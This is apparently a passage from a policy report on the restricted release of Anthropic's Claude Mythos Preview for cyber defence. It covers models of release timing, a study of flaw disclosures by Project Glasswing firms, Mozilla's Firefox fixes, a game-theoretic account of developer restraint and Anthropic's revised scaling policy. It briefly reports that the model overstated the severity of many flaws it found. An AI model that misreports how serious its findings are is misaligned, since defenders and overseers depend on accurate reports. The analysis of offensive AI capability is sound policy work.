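| Release the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
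| Give selected defenders early access, then release the weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under controlled access | 18.3% |
| Release the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The 43.6% in the first row is the share of settings in which publishing the weights is best, not the probability that developers should publish them. Commey spread the settings evenly over ranges he chose, and nothing suggests that the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere in those ranges. Changing the ranges also changes the shares considerably. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings when he narrows them and 32.3% when he widens them. In 118 of the 642 settings where the defender-first window is best, its advantage is too small to matter.

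How the shares change is more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% when sophisticated attackers are in the slowest quarter for finding substitutes to 12.9% when they are in the fastest. The case for lasting control may therefore depend more on how many ordinary criminals a public release would help than on how soon a foreign intelligence agency catches up.

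None of the four policies quite matches what Anthropic did. Commey uses "public release" to mean downloadable weights, whereas Anthropic sold Fable 5 as a hosted model that it could still control. His results are therefore of little help in judging whether Anthropic should have released Fable 5 earlier or later. They are more relevant to whether a developer should ever publish the weights of such a model.

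### Where the two analyses agree and differ

Both analyses support giving defenders early access under some conditions, and in both its value depends heavily on how quickly defenders can act. When Landolt and colleagues varied each success rate in their game, the rates for testing and writing patches had the largest effect on the defender's losses. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) similarly concludes that when flaws in connected computer systems are found faster, the capacity to repair them becomes the limit on security. A longer head start may therefore achieve little if the developer gives defenders a powerful tool for finding flaws but no help with fixing them.

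The two analyses differ mainly over whether attackers can get the capability during the window. Landolt and colleagues in effect assume they cannot, which means setting λ to zero until the window ends. Doing so in Commey's formula, with μ still at 2.5, raises the probability of a useful head start from 0.33 to 0.35 for a 63-day window, from 0.58 to 0.68 for a 168-day window, and from 0.72 to 1 with no time limit. At these rates, the disagreement hardly affects a two-month window but becomes important for one of six months or more.

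Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, especially measurements of how long capable attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag roughly indicates how long attackers would wait for a comparable open-weight model, but they may steal a model sooner or need months to make good use of a public one.

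Researchers would also have to measure the time from a defender's first use of a model to a patch on users' machines. In May Anthropic reported that software makers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average leaves out the slow cases because it covers only finished patches, and makers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then. Anthropic's dashboard of flaws of all severities in open-source software lists 629 known patches for 5,087 reported flaws as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

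Whether a head start reduces harm also depends on how many of the relevant defenders get early access, and on how many people would commit attacks only if the model were easy to get. Landolt and colleagues assume that early access reaches every defender who matters, whereas Commey allows for it reaching only some of them. A developer could estimate its coverage by comparing the software its partners maintain with the software attackers most often target. The number of casual attackers is harder to estimate because a developer that restricts its model never observes them, but attempts to misuse the safeguarded public version give some indication.

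Commey recommends that developers tie the length of a head start to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes. A head start with a fixed end date can end before defenders have finished, or continue long after attackers have found a substitute for the model. Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards instead. Those safeguards limit what the public can do with the model, and a developer can have them ready while most of the flaws its partners have found remain unpatched.

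## What happened to software security after the restricted release of Mythos

By November 2026, researchers could begin to measure how defenders had used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms that received the model first with Chinese and Russian firms that could not get it. Mosk found that the firms with access made many more flaws public and did not become slower to fix them. It is much less clear that this prevented any attacks.

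### How the study compares firms

Publicly disclosed software flaws normally receive an identifier in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry gives the date, the maker of the software and often who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws in Chinese products that appeared only in China's national database. He used two catalogues of known attacks to determine when attackers had first used a flaw.

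The 13 members of the group with access are the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any stage, whereas companies elsewhere may have joined when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Many of the Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

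American firms publish far more flaws than Chinese ones, so Mosk compared growth rates instead of totals. He took the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and fitted this equation:

log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × G + ε

where

- N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month,
- α is a constant for each firm, which removes lasting differences between firms,
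- δ is a constant for each month, which removes changes that affect all firms alike,
- G is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it got access and 0 otherwise,
- β is the effect of access, and
- ε is whatever the other terms do not explain.

Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since *e* to the power 0.784 is about 2.19, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate.

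### More flaws, including serious ones

Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 36 more a month after it. Disclosures of flaws that allow above-average damage rose by about 150%, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled.

AI models are especially good at finding memory errors, because a crash confirms them automatically. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, increased about as much as flaws that a test can confirm. A firm usually reserves a CVE identifier once it has confirmed a flaw. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, and disclosures that had waited more than 90 days did not increase, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

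Flaws did not take longer to fix, at least among those Mosk could observe. Glasswing firms if anything fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative faster than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass other people's fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so.

These measurements leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or published. Glasswing's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. There could be a large backlog of unfixed flaws that doesn't affect his figures.

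### How well the result holds up

Mosk repeated the calculation in several ways to see whether something other than access to the model could explain the rise. The table shows his estimates converted to percentages.

| Calculation | What it tests | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison with 267 Chinese firms | | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | Whether very small firms distort the result | About 90% |
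| Russian firms added | Whether the result depends on China alone | 120% |
| Each Glasswing firm left out in turn | Whether one firm drives the result | 100% to 139% |
| Separate trend for Glasswing firms, with data from January 2024 | Whether their disclosures were already growing faster | 99% |
| Imaginary launch a year earlier | Whether the method finds effects that do not exist | No effect |
| Separate effect for the period from February 2026 | Whether Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, explains the rise | 63% |
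| 26 large firms outside China, up to May | Whether Chinese firms are a poor comparison | 40% |

The Russian check adds almost no evidence, because the nine Russian firms had only ten flaws in the period. The last two rows are more informative. Chinese firms could not use any American model, so the main comparison measures the advantage of having American AI, including the stronger models released over the summer. Large firms outside China could buy the public models, so comparing against them gives a better estimate of what Mythos Preview itself added.

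Both lower estimates may be too low. The February check attributes part of March's rise to Opus 4.6, although some partners were already using Mythos Preview that month. The 26 firms outside China include Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs through Glasswing, according to Anthropic's May update. If other firms in this group also had the model, the comparison understates its effect. The 40% estimate is also imprecise because it covers only two months after the launch. A reasonable estimate is that Mythos Preview alone contributed a rise of roughly half, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

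The information on who found the flaws also complicates the result. Internal teams at the average Glasswing firm went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the model helped. But reports from outsiders rose from 18 a month to 54, a larger increase in number, and most outsiders did not have Mythos Preview. Many were newcomers whom nobody had credited with a flaw in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, or the publicity around Mythos may have drawn them to these products. (In total, the average firm's disclosures quadrupled. Mosk's estimate is lower because it gives each firm equal weight, and Microsoft and Google grew far more than most.)

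Differences in national rules could have biased the comparison. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it restricts sharing details abroad. If the authorities had told firms to publish less after April, American firms would have looked better by comparison without changing anything. But Mosk found that after the launch Chinese makers published 62 flaws in their own products a month, up from 46, and independent bodies published 123 flaws in Chinese products, up from 99. His data exclude flaws that never reached a public database.

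Anthropic also chose some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they might have searched their code harder in 2026 anyway. The tests with an imaginary launch and a separate trend show that the gap between these firms and the Chinese ones was not simply already widening. The tests cannot rule out another change in spring 2026 that affected only large American firms.

### Whether it prevented attacks

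Mosk found no sign that the surge in disclosures led to more attacks, even though publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because a smaller share of the flaws was already being exploited at publication.

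The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose a group of firms publishes 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 1.5%. If a better search tool finds another 400 a month that no attacker is using, the share halves to 0.75%, but attackers still exploit 6. Something like this seems to have happened. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

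Both findings are uncertain. The fall in the share is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the 26 large firms elsewhere. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". His estimate for the number of flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%, and his one-month estimate is compatible even with a doubling. Mosk also counts flaws rather than attacks, and a single flaw can be used in one break-in or in thousands.

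The number of zero-days that attackers exploit has not changed since the launch, though it should eventually fall if early access lets firms repair flaws before attackers find them. It may be too early to expect a fall, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms together have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. Better AI tools might also have let attackers exploit more flaws in 2026 if these firms had not repaired so many.

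The study gives some reassurance about the danger of publishing so many flaws. Attackers did not noticeably use the additional flaws, even though a standard forecasting system rated them just as likely to attract attackers as earlier ones. Demonstration exploits, which researchers often publish, did increase in proportion to the flaws, and the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code within three months rose by about two-thirds.

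A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and Mosk has no data on installations. Users who update promptly probably gained from the additional patches, but those who do not may be worse off than before, because each patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, and ready-made exploits now exist for more flaws.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

The best-documented case is the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, had access to the model but was not a launch partner, so it is not in Mosk's main group. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

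At first it was unclear how serious the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities were. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the official advisory credited Claude with only three CVE entries, and inferred that many of the rest were probably minor. Mozilla later said that 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff, and that three entries for Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs in total. Counting CVE entries, as Mosk does, can therefore miss a large share of the bugs that some software makers fix.

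Mozilla gives a high rating to any bug with certain warning signs, without building an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it to take over the browser. Most attackers would have to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Logs of the search show that the model repeatedly tried one method of escape that Mozilla had blocked with an earlier change to the browser's design. The model was faster than human researchers, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs.

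Mozilla's results with Mythos also depended on its own software and staff. Anthropic says that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Between the two releases, Mozilla built and improved a system that splits the code among many copies of a model, requires each copy to prove its finding with a working test, and discards duplicates. Mozilla had already found serious bugs this way with public models. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes. A small project using Mythos without such a system and team would not have got the same result.

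### Anthropic's and Epoch AI's totals

Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws, dated 22 May, comes from about 50 partners. It covers more organisations than Mosk's 13 firms and includes flaws that were still secret, so it is a better guide to how many flaws partners found. But it is much harder to check, because Anthropic published neither a list of the flaws nor a breakdown by partner.

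The company reported that its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. This partly answers critics who asked in April how many false alarms the model raised, and suggests that the model tends to overstate severity.

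Few of these open-source flaws had patches. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. By 2 November the proportion had doubled to 12%, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Even so, open-source projects have been slower to patch than the commercial makers in Mosk's study, probably because those companies pay staff to repair their code, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

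VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's published records and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of the flaws it found, and expects more of the rest to be patched before Anthropic reports them as time passes. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

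Epoch AI (2026) has since extended its monthly count of high and critical flaws at 21 organisations. It counted about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with a previous high of about 490 before Mythos Preview was announced. This agrees with Mosk's finding but does not independently confirm it, because both use the same public catalogue and cover many of the same firms. Epoch AI also has no comparison group to show how many of these flaws would have been discovered anyway.

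A single company can also change these totals considerably. According to Mosk's data, Oracle averaged about 719 flaws a month from June to September, more than either Microsoft or Google and up from 28 before the launch. Oracle was not a launch partner and has traditionally published its patches in quarterly batches.

### Independent researchers

Many security researchers earn money from bug bounties, which software makers pay to outsiders for each valid report. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, but the companies whose code they searched now had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, judging by researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code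 outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

The 57% fall was small in absolute terms for most individuals, because most researchers are credited with few flaws. For the 981 who had concentrated on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Some of the fall may continue a decline that began in 2025. Mosk attributes it to the companies' own teams finding the flaws first. Established researchers may also have lost credit to the newcomers who were sending these companies so many reports.

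The move was useful because experienced researchers began to examine software that the new model had not reached. Its effect on their income is unknown. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reports that several bounty programmes either closed or banned AI-written reports after receiving many poor submissions. Some researchers may therefore have lost income for reasons that had little to do with Glasswing.

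### Excluded countries

Chinese firms published more flaws after April, rising from 157 a month to 193, but they fell behind because the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew much faster. They also had weaker tools. GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in an American government evaluation, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control set by a private company.

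This gap also puts people outside China at risk. Attackers build large networks of hijacked routers and cameras, including those made by the Chinese companies Tenda and TOTOLINK, and can use these networks against targets anywhere. Still, the security case for excluding Chinese firms is strong. Under the two-day rule, a Chinese company that used Mythos Preview to search its products would have to tell the Chinese government about each flaw, possibly before it had a fix. The company could use the model to find flaws in American software just as easily.

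### Who should choose which systems come first

Anthropic decided which eligible organisations got the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* objects that a private company is unilaterally deciding "which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". If the company overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

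Schneier agrees that starting with the largest software makers was sensible, and he thinks Anthropic is trying to act responsibly. He worries about systems such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software, which differ from the popular programs that AI models learn from. Mythos Preview probably finds fewer flaws in these systems by itself, but an attacker who knows the field could guide it. Defenders would need both the model and the same expertise, and fifty companies cannot supply both for every field. Schneier proposes independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

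The best reply is that somebody had to choose quickly, and that the choice protected many people outside the programme. Anthropic estimates that its first partners' repairs benefit billions of people. No public body was ready to allocate access in April, and waiting for one to set up a fair procedure would have taken time that defenders needed. Governments do not necessarily choose more fairly. The American government's order in June shut out all foreign users, including those in allied countries.

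Anthropic has since addressed part of the complaint. It added power, water and healthcare organisations in June and has taken applications through its programme since October. Anthropic says the June expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with partners, open-source maintainers and the US government.

This reply justifies the order in which Anthropic gave out access better than it justifies the company's sole control over access. The urgency in April did not require Anthropic to keep most of its partners' names secret months later. It has not named the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot work out which hospital suppliers or power companies are still waiting for access. Mosk's data cannot show this either, because specialised software that few people study rarely appears in public catalogues of flaws. Anthropic could let an independent auditor compare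 its confidential partner list with the systems that hospitals and power grids depend on, without revealing any unpatched flaw.

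## Whether self-restraint survives competition

A developer that withholds a model loses sales at once. If a rival soon sells the same capability to everyone, attackers can buy it there, and the first developer has given up revenue without protecting anybody. A company that expects this may decide not to withhold its model. The strength of this argument depends on how soon rivals catch up, what they do with their own models, and how much the restraint costs.

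### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each finished a model that is good at attacking software. Each decides whether to release or withhold it without knowing what the other will do. In the table, developer A's result comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented and combine profit with whatever value each developer places on preventing attacks.

| | B withholds | B releases |
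|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to release or withhold a model, and a higher payoff is better. If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless.

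A developer that releases alone may lose customers, damage its reputation or have to pay victims of an attack. If these losses reduce its payoff by 2 points, it gets 2 instead of 4. A then prefers to withhold if B withholds, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to release if B releases. Mutual restraint and mutual release are therefore both stable, because neither company gains by changing its choice alone.

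The outcome depends on what A and B expect of each other. If A thinks B will withhold with probability *p*, withholding gives A 3*p* on average and releasing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so withholding is better when *p* is above one half. With a penalty of *d* points, where *d* is more than 1, withholding is better when *p* is above 1/*d*. A penalty of 4 points would therefore keep A from releasing if it thought B was more than 25% likely to withhold.

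The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it still applies when both companies release. A company that releases a dangerous model alone attracts the blame, but when two do it, each can point to the other. Public disapproval can make restraint possible in this game, but does not make it the only stable outcome. If a fine reliably took 2 points from every company that released, mutual release would leave each with −1. Withholding would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so restraint would be the only stable outcome.

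Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. If one release is enough to undo it, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five rivals and 31% with eleven. GovAI counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar safety frameworks. Not all of them can build a model like Claude Mythos, but the number that can is growing.

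Restraint is easier to sustain because developers face this choice again with each new model. Each could withhold for as long as the other does, and release from then on if the other releases. Without any penalty, a company that releases first gains 1 point once and loses 2 in every later round. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. That incentive disappears if a company believes that a lead in the current round will decide the whole contest, because later rounds then count for little.

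### How long to wait for a rival

Developers also choose how long to withhold a model, often without knowing whether attackers already have a substitute. Suppose that waiting costs a developer 1 unit a month in lost sales and, until a substitute exists, prevents harm that the developer values at 2 units a month. After that, waiting prevents nothing. The chance that no substitute exists after *t* months is exp(−*t*/4), so one takes four months to appear on average.

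The developer can then expect a benefit of 2 × exp(−*t*/4) from each further month of waiting. It should stop waiting when this falls to 1, the monthly cost, at *t* = 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 months. At that point the chance that a substitute exists is one half, so half the time the developer releases its model when withholding it would still have done some good.

A developer that could see substitutes appear would withhold its model until the first one arrived, four months on average, and its expected net benefit would rise from about 1.2 units to 4. Reliable information about rivals' models can therefore prolong restraint even if nobody becomes more altruistic.

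Commey's model of private incentives also allows for a developer that counts only part of the harm it prevents by waiting. If that harm amounts to 8 units a month for society and the developer counts a quarter of it, the developer releases after 2.8 months, although waiting 8.3 months would be best for society. A developer that counts an eighth or less doesn't wait at all.

These results depend heavily on the assumed four months for a substitute to appear. At the rate Commey uses to illustrate sophisticated attackers, a substitute takes about 12.6 months on average, and the same developer would wait 8.8 months. Commey also defines a substitute as a model adequate for a particular task. A rival's model may replace the withheld one for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network, so a developer may have good reason to release some abilities before others.

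### What OpenAI released after Mythos Preview

The two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview offer a real test of the argument.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | The highest tiers of a programme for vetted defenders |
| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
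| 7 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Wider access to Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | The public, with cybersecurity requests blocked |

SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI said instead that it was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months.

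GPT-5.5 was a more serious challenge to Anthropic's restraint, because ordinary customers could use it just over two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Mosk reports the scores from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested several models on ExploitBench, a measure of the share of attack goals a model achieves when it builds exploits.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Share of Mythos Preview's score | Access |
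|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 100% | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 71% | Public, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 67% | Public, with safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 37% | Open weights |

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 is closer to Mythos Preview in capability. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* quotes a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly on par with Mythos Preview. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts.

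The two sets of results are compatible. GPT-5.5 may have been nearly as good as Mythos at attacking an undefended network but worse at building exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most. Attackers using the public version of GPT-5.5 also had to get past its safeguards. So in late April, Anthropic could still reasonably believe that restricting Mythos kept something useful from attackers.

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because nobody can control who uses them after release. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Counting from 7 April, that lag would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. It could well have taken longer, since Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. In the timing example, a developer that expected to wait seven months on average for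 a substitute would stop withholding its model after 4.9 months.

By the time an open model catches up, however, the developer may be restricting a better one. Anthropic had moved on to Claude Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 by November. Restricting each generation gives defenders only a few months' head start, but Anthropic can keep doing this for as long as it stays ahead. If it loses its lead, withholding a model will no longer keep its capabilities from attackers, who can get them elsewhere.

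### Whether OpenAI copied the gate or undercut it

Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept the most permissive versions of its models for approved users. It had begun vetting defenders before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it did not take the whole idea from its rival. But it undercut Anthropic by selling the public a model with much of the same ability and by planning to admit far more defenders.

The companies disagreed in part about how many defenders needed access. Anthropic started with organisations whose software mattered to very many people. OpenAI argued in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A hospital's security team could benefit from OpenAI's approach well before Anthropic invited it to join Project Glasswing, but OpenAI's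 approach also carries a greater chance of admitting somebody dishonest.

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale about seven weeks after GPT-5.5, whereas the simple game predicts that a company will release its model as soon as its rival does. Anthropic attributed the June release to better safeguards, but a company worried about losing customers to GPT-5.5 might have chosen much the same date, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

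The game also leaves out the option both companies eventually chose, which was to sell everyone a version with safeguards and restrict access to the permissive one. This option recovers most of the revenue. A company already selling Fable 5 would gain relatively little by selling Mythos 5 to everyone, so even a modest loss of reputation could outweigh the gain. Anthropic had far more to gain from a general release in April, when its restrictions also kept its best model for programming and research off the market.

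This may explain why the restriction on the whole model ended after nine weeks while the restrictions on permissive versions were still in place in late November. Over the same period the companies' rules became more alike. Anthropic began taking applications from security teams, as OpenAI already did, and OpenAI stopped accepting individual applicants for its upper tier. Competition had not led either company to sell its permissive models to everyone.

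The record covers only two companies and less than eight months. Both companies had reason to fear a penalty from Washington as well as from customers, because the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market in June. Self-restraint would face a harder test if a third developer sold an equally capable model with few safeguards and took customers from both.

### How Anthropic tied its pledge to its lead

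Before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed its written commitments because of competition. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough.

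Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated the steps it would take by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations, but it does not cover the one in the fourth row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it promises to delay |
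|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
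| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind and its protections are weak or unknown | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

In the first situation, Anthropic will delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses when competitors get close, which is when a company is under the most pressure to release.

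A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet this definition, so the promise did not apply to it, however far ahead the company was in cybersecurity.

Anthropic clarified on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, that it can still pause when the appendix does not require it. In version 3.4, from July, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in other cases to make its models safer. This is consistent with its decision to withhold Mythos Preview at its own discretion, but it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

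The earlier pledge was also weaker than it sounded. GovAI points out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer seemed likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

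According to GovAI, Anthropic's old and new policies differ mainly in their starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned for strong protections and could weaken them if its competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it promises less at first and adds stronger protections if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

### The case for the change

Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the first version of the game above, the careful company is the player that withholds alone and gets nothing.

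A lone pause might not persuade other developers to stop, because the evidence of danger can be inconclusive. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also left the question open, and newer models tend to appear before such trials finish.

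Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects this uncertain period to last a long time. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that if Anthropic stopped during it, most people would probably think the company was raising a false alarm. He does not rule out pausing to warn people as the best option one day, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to a pause in advance.

Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet in time. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves once the models reached certain abilities. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as offering models only in very limited settings.

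Researchers at GovAI first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, then came to view it more favourably. They write that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is more critical but agrees that it is better to break a commitment openly than quietly later.

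### The case against it

A pledge to pause can be valuable even if the company would probably break it. GovAI says that a company that released a model despite such a pledge would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. An actual pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A published report that admits a high risk and justifies the release would not have the same effect. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

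Some people felt that Anthropic had broken a promise to them. Commenters on Karnofsky's LessWrong forum post wrote that employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. One argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what.

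Anthropic gave weak government interest in AI safety as one reason for the change. One critic replied that the company's leaders could increase that interest by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another said the leaders could make money from a share offering, which gives them a reason to be persuaded by arguments against a pause.

Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the problem differently. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, in which everybody would gain if everybody held back. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he means that some developers would race ahead even if the others had stopped, their results in the game would differ from Anthropic's, and only a penalty, not better information, could persuade them to hold back.

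Anthropic has a strong argument against promising to stop alone, but the condition it chose instead is hard for anyone else to check. The condition depends on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, which the policy does not define in months or test scores. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, for example, Mythos Preview was four or five months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, but it is unclear from the policy whether a lead of that size would have been enough. A company that earns its revenue by releasing models has an obvious reason to decide that its lead has gone. Anthropic could publish the minimum lead that would count and let an outside group measure whether it has one.

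### Proposals to restrain everyone together

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called it alarming that developers looked set to build superhuman systems without stronger industry-wide safety mechanisms. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Perez, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

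In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to letting outside evaluators work inside his company.

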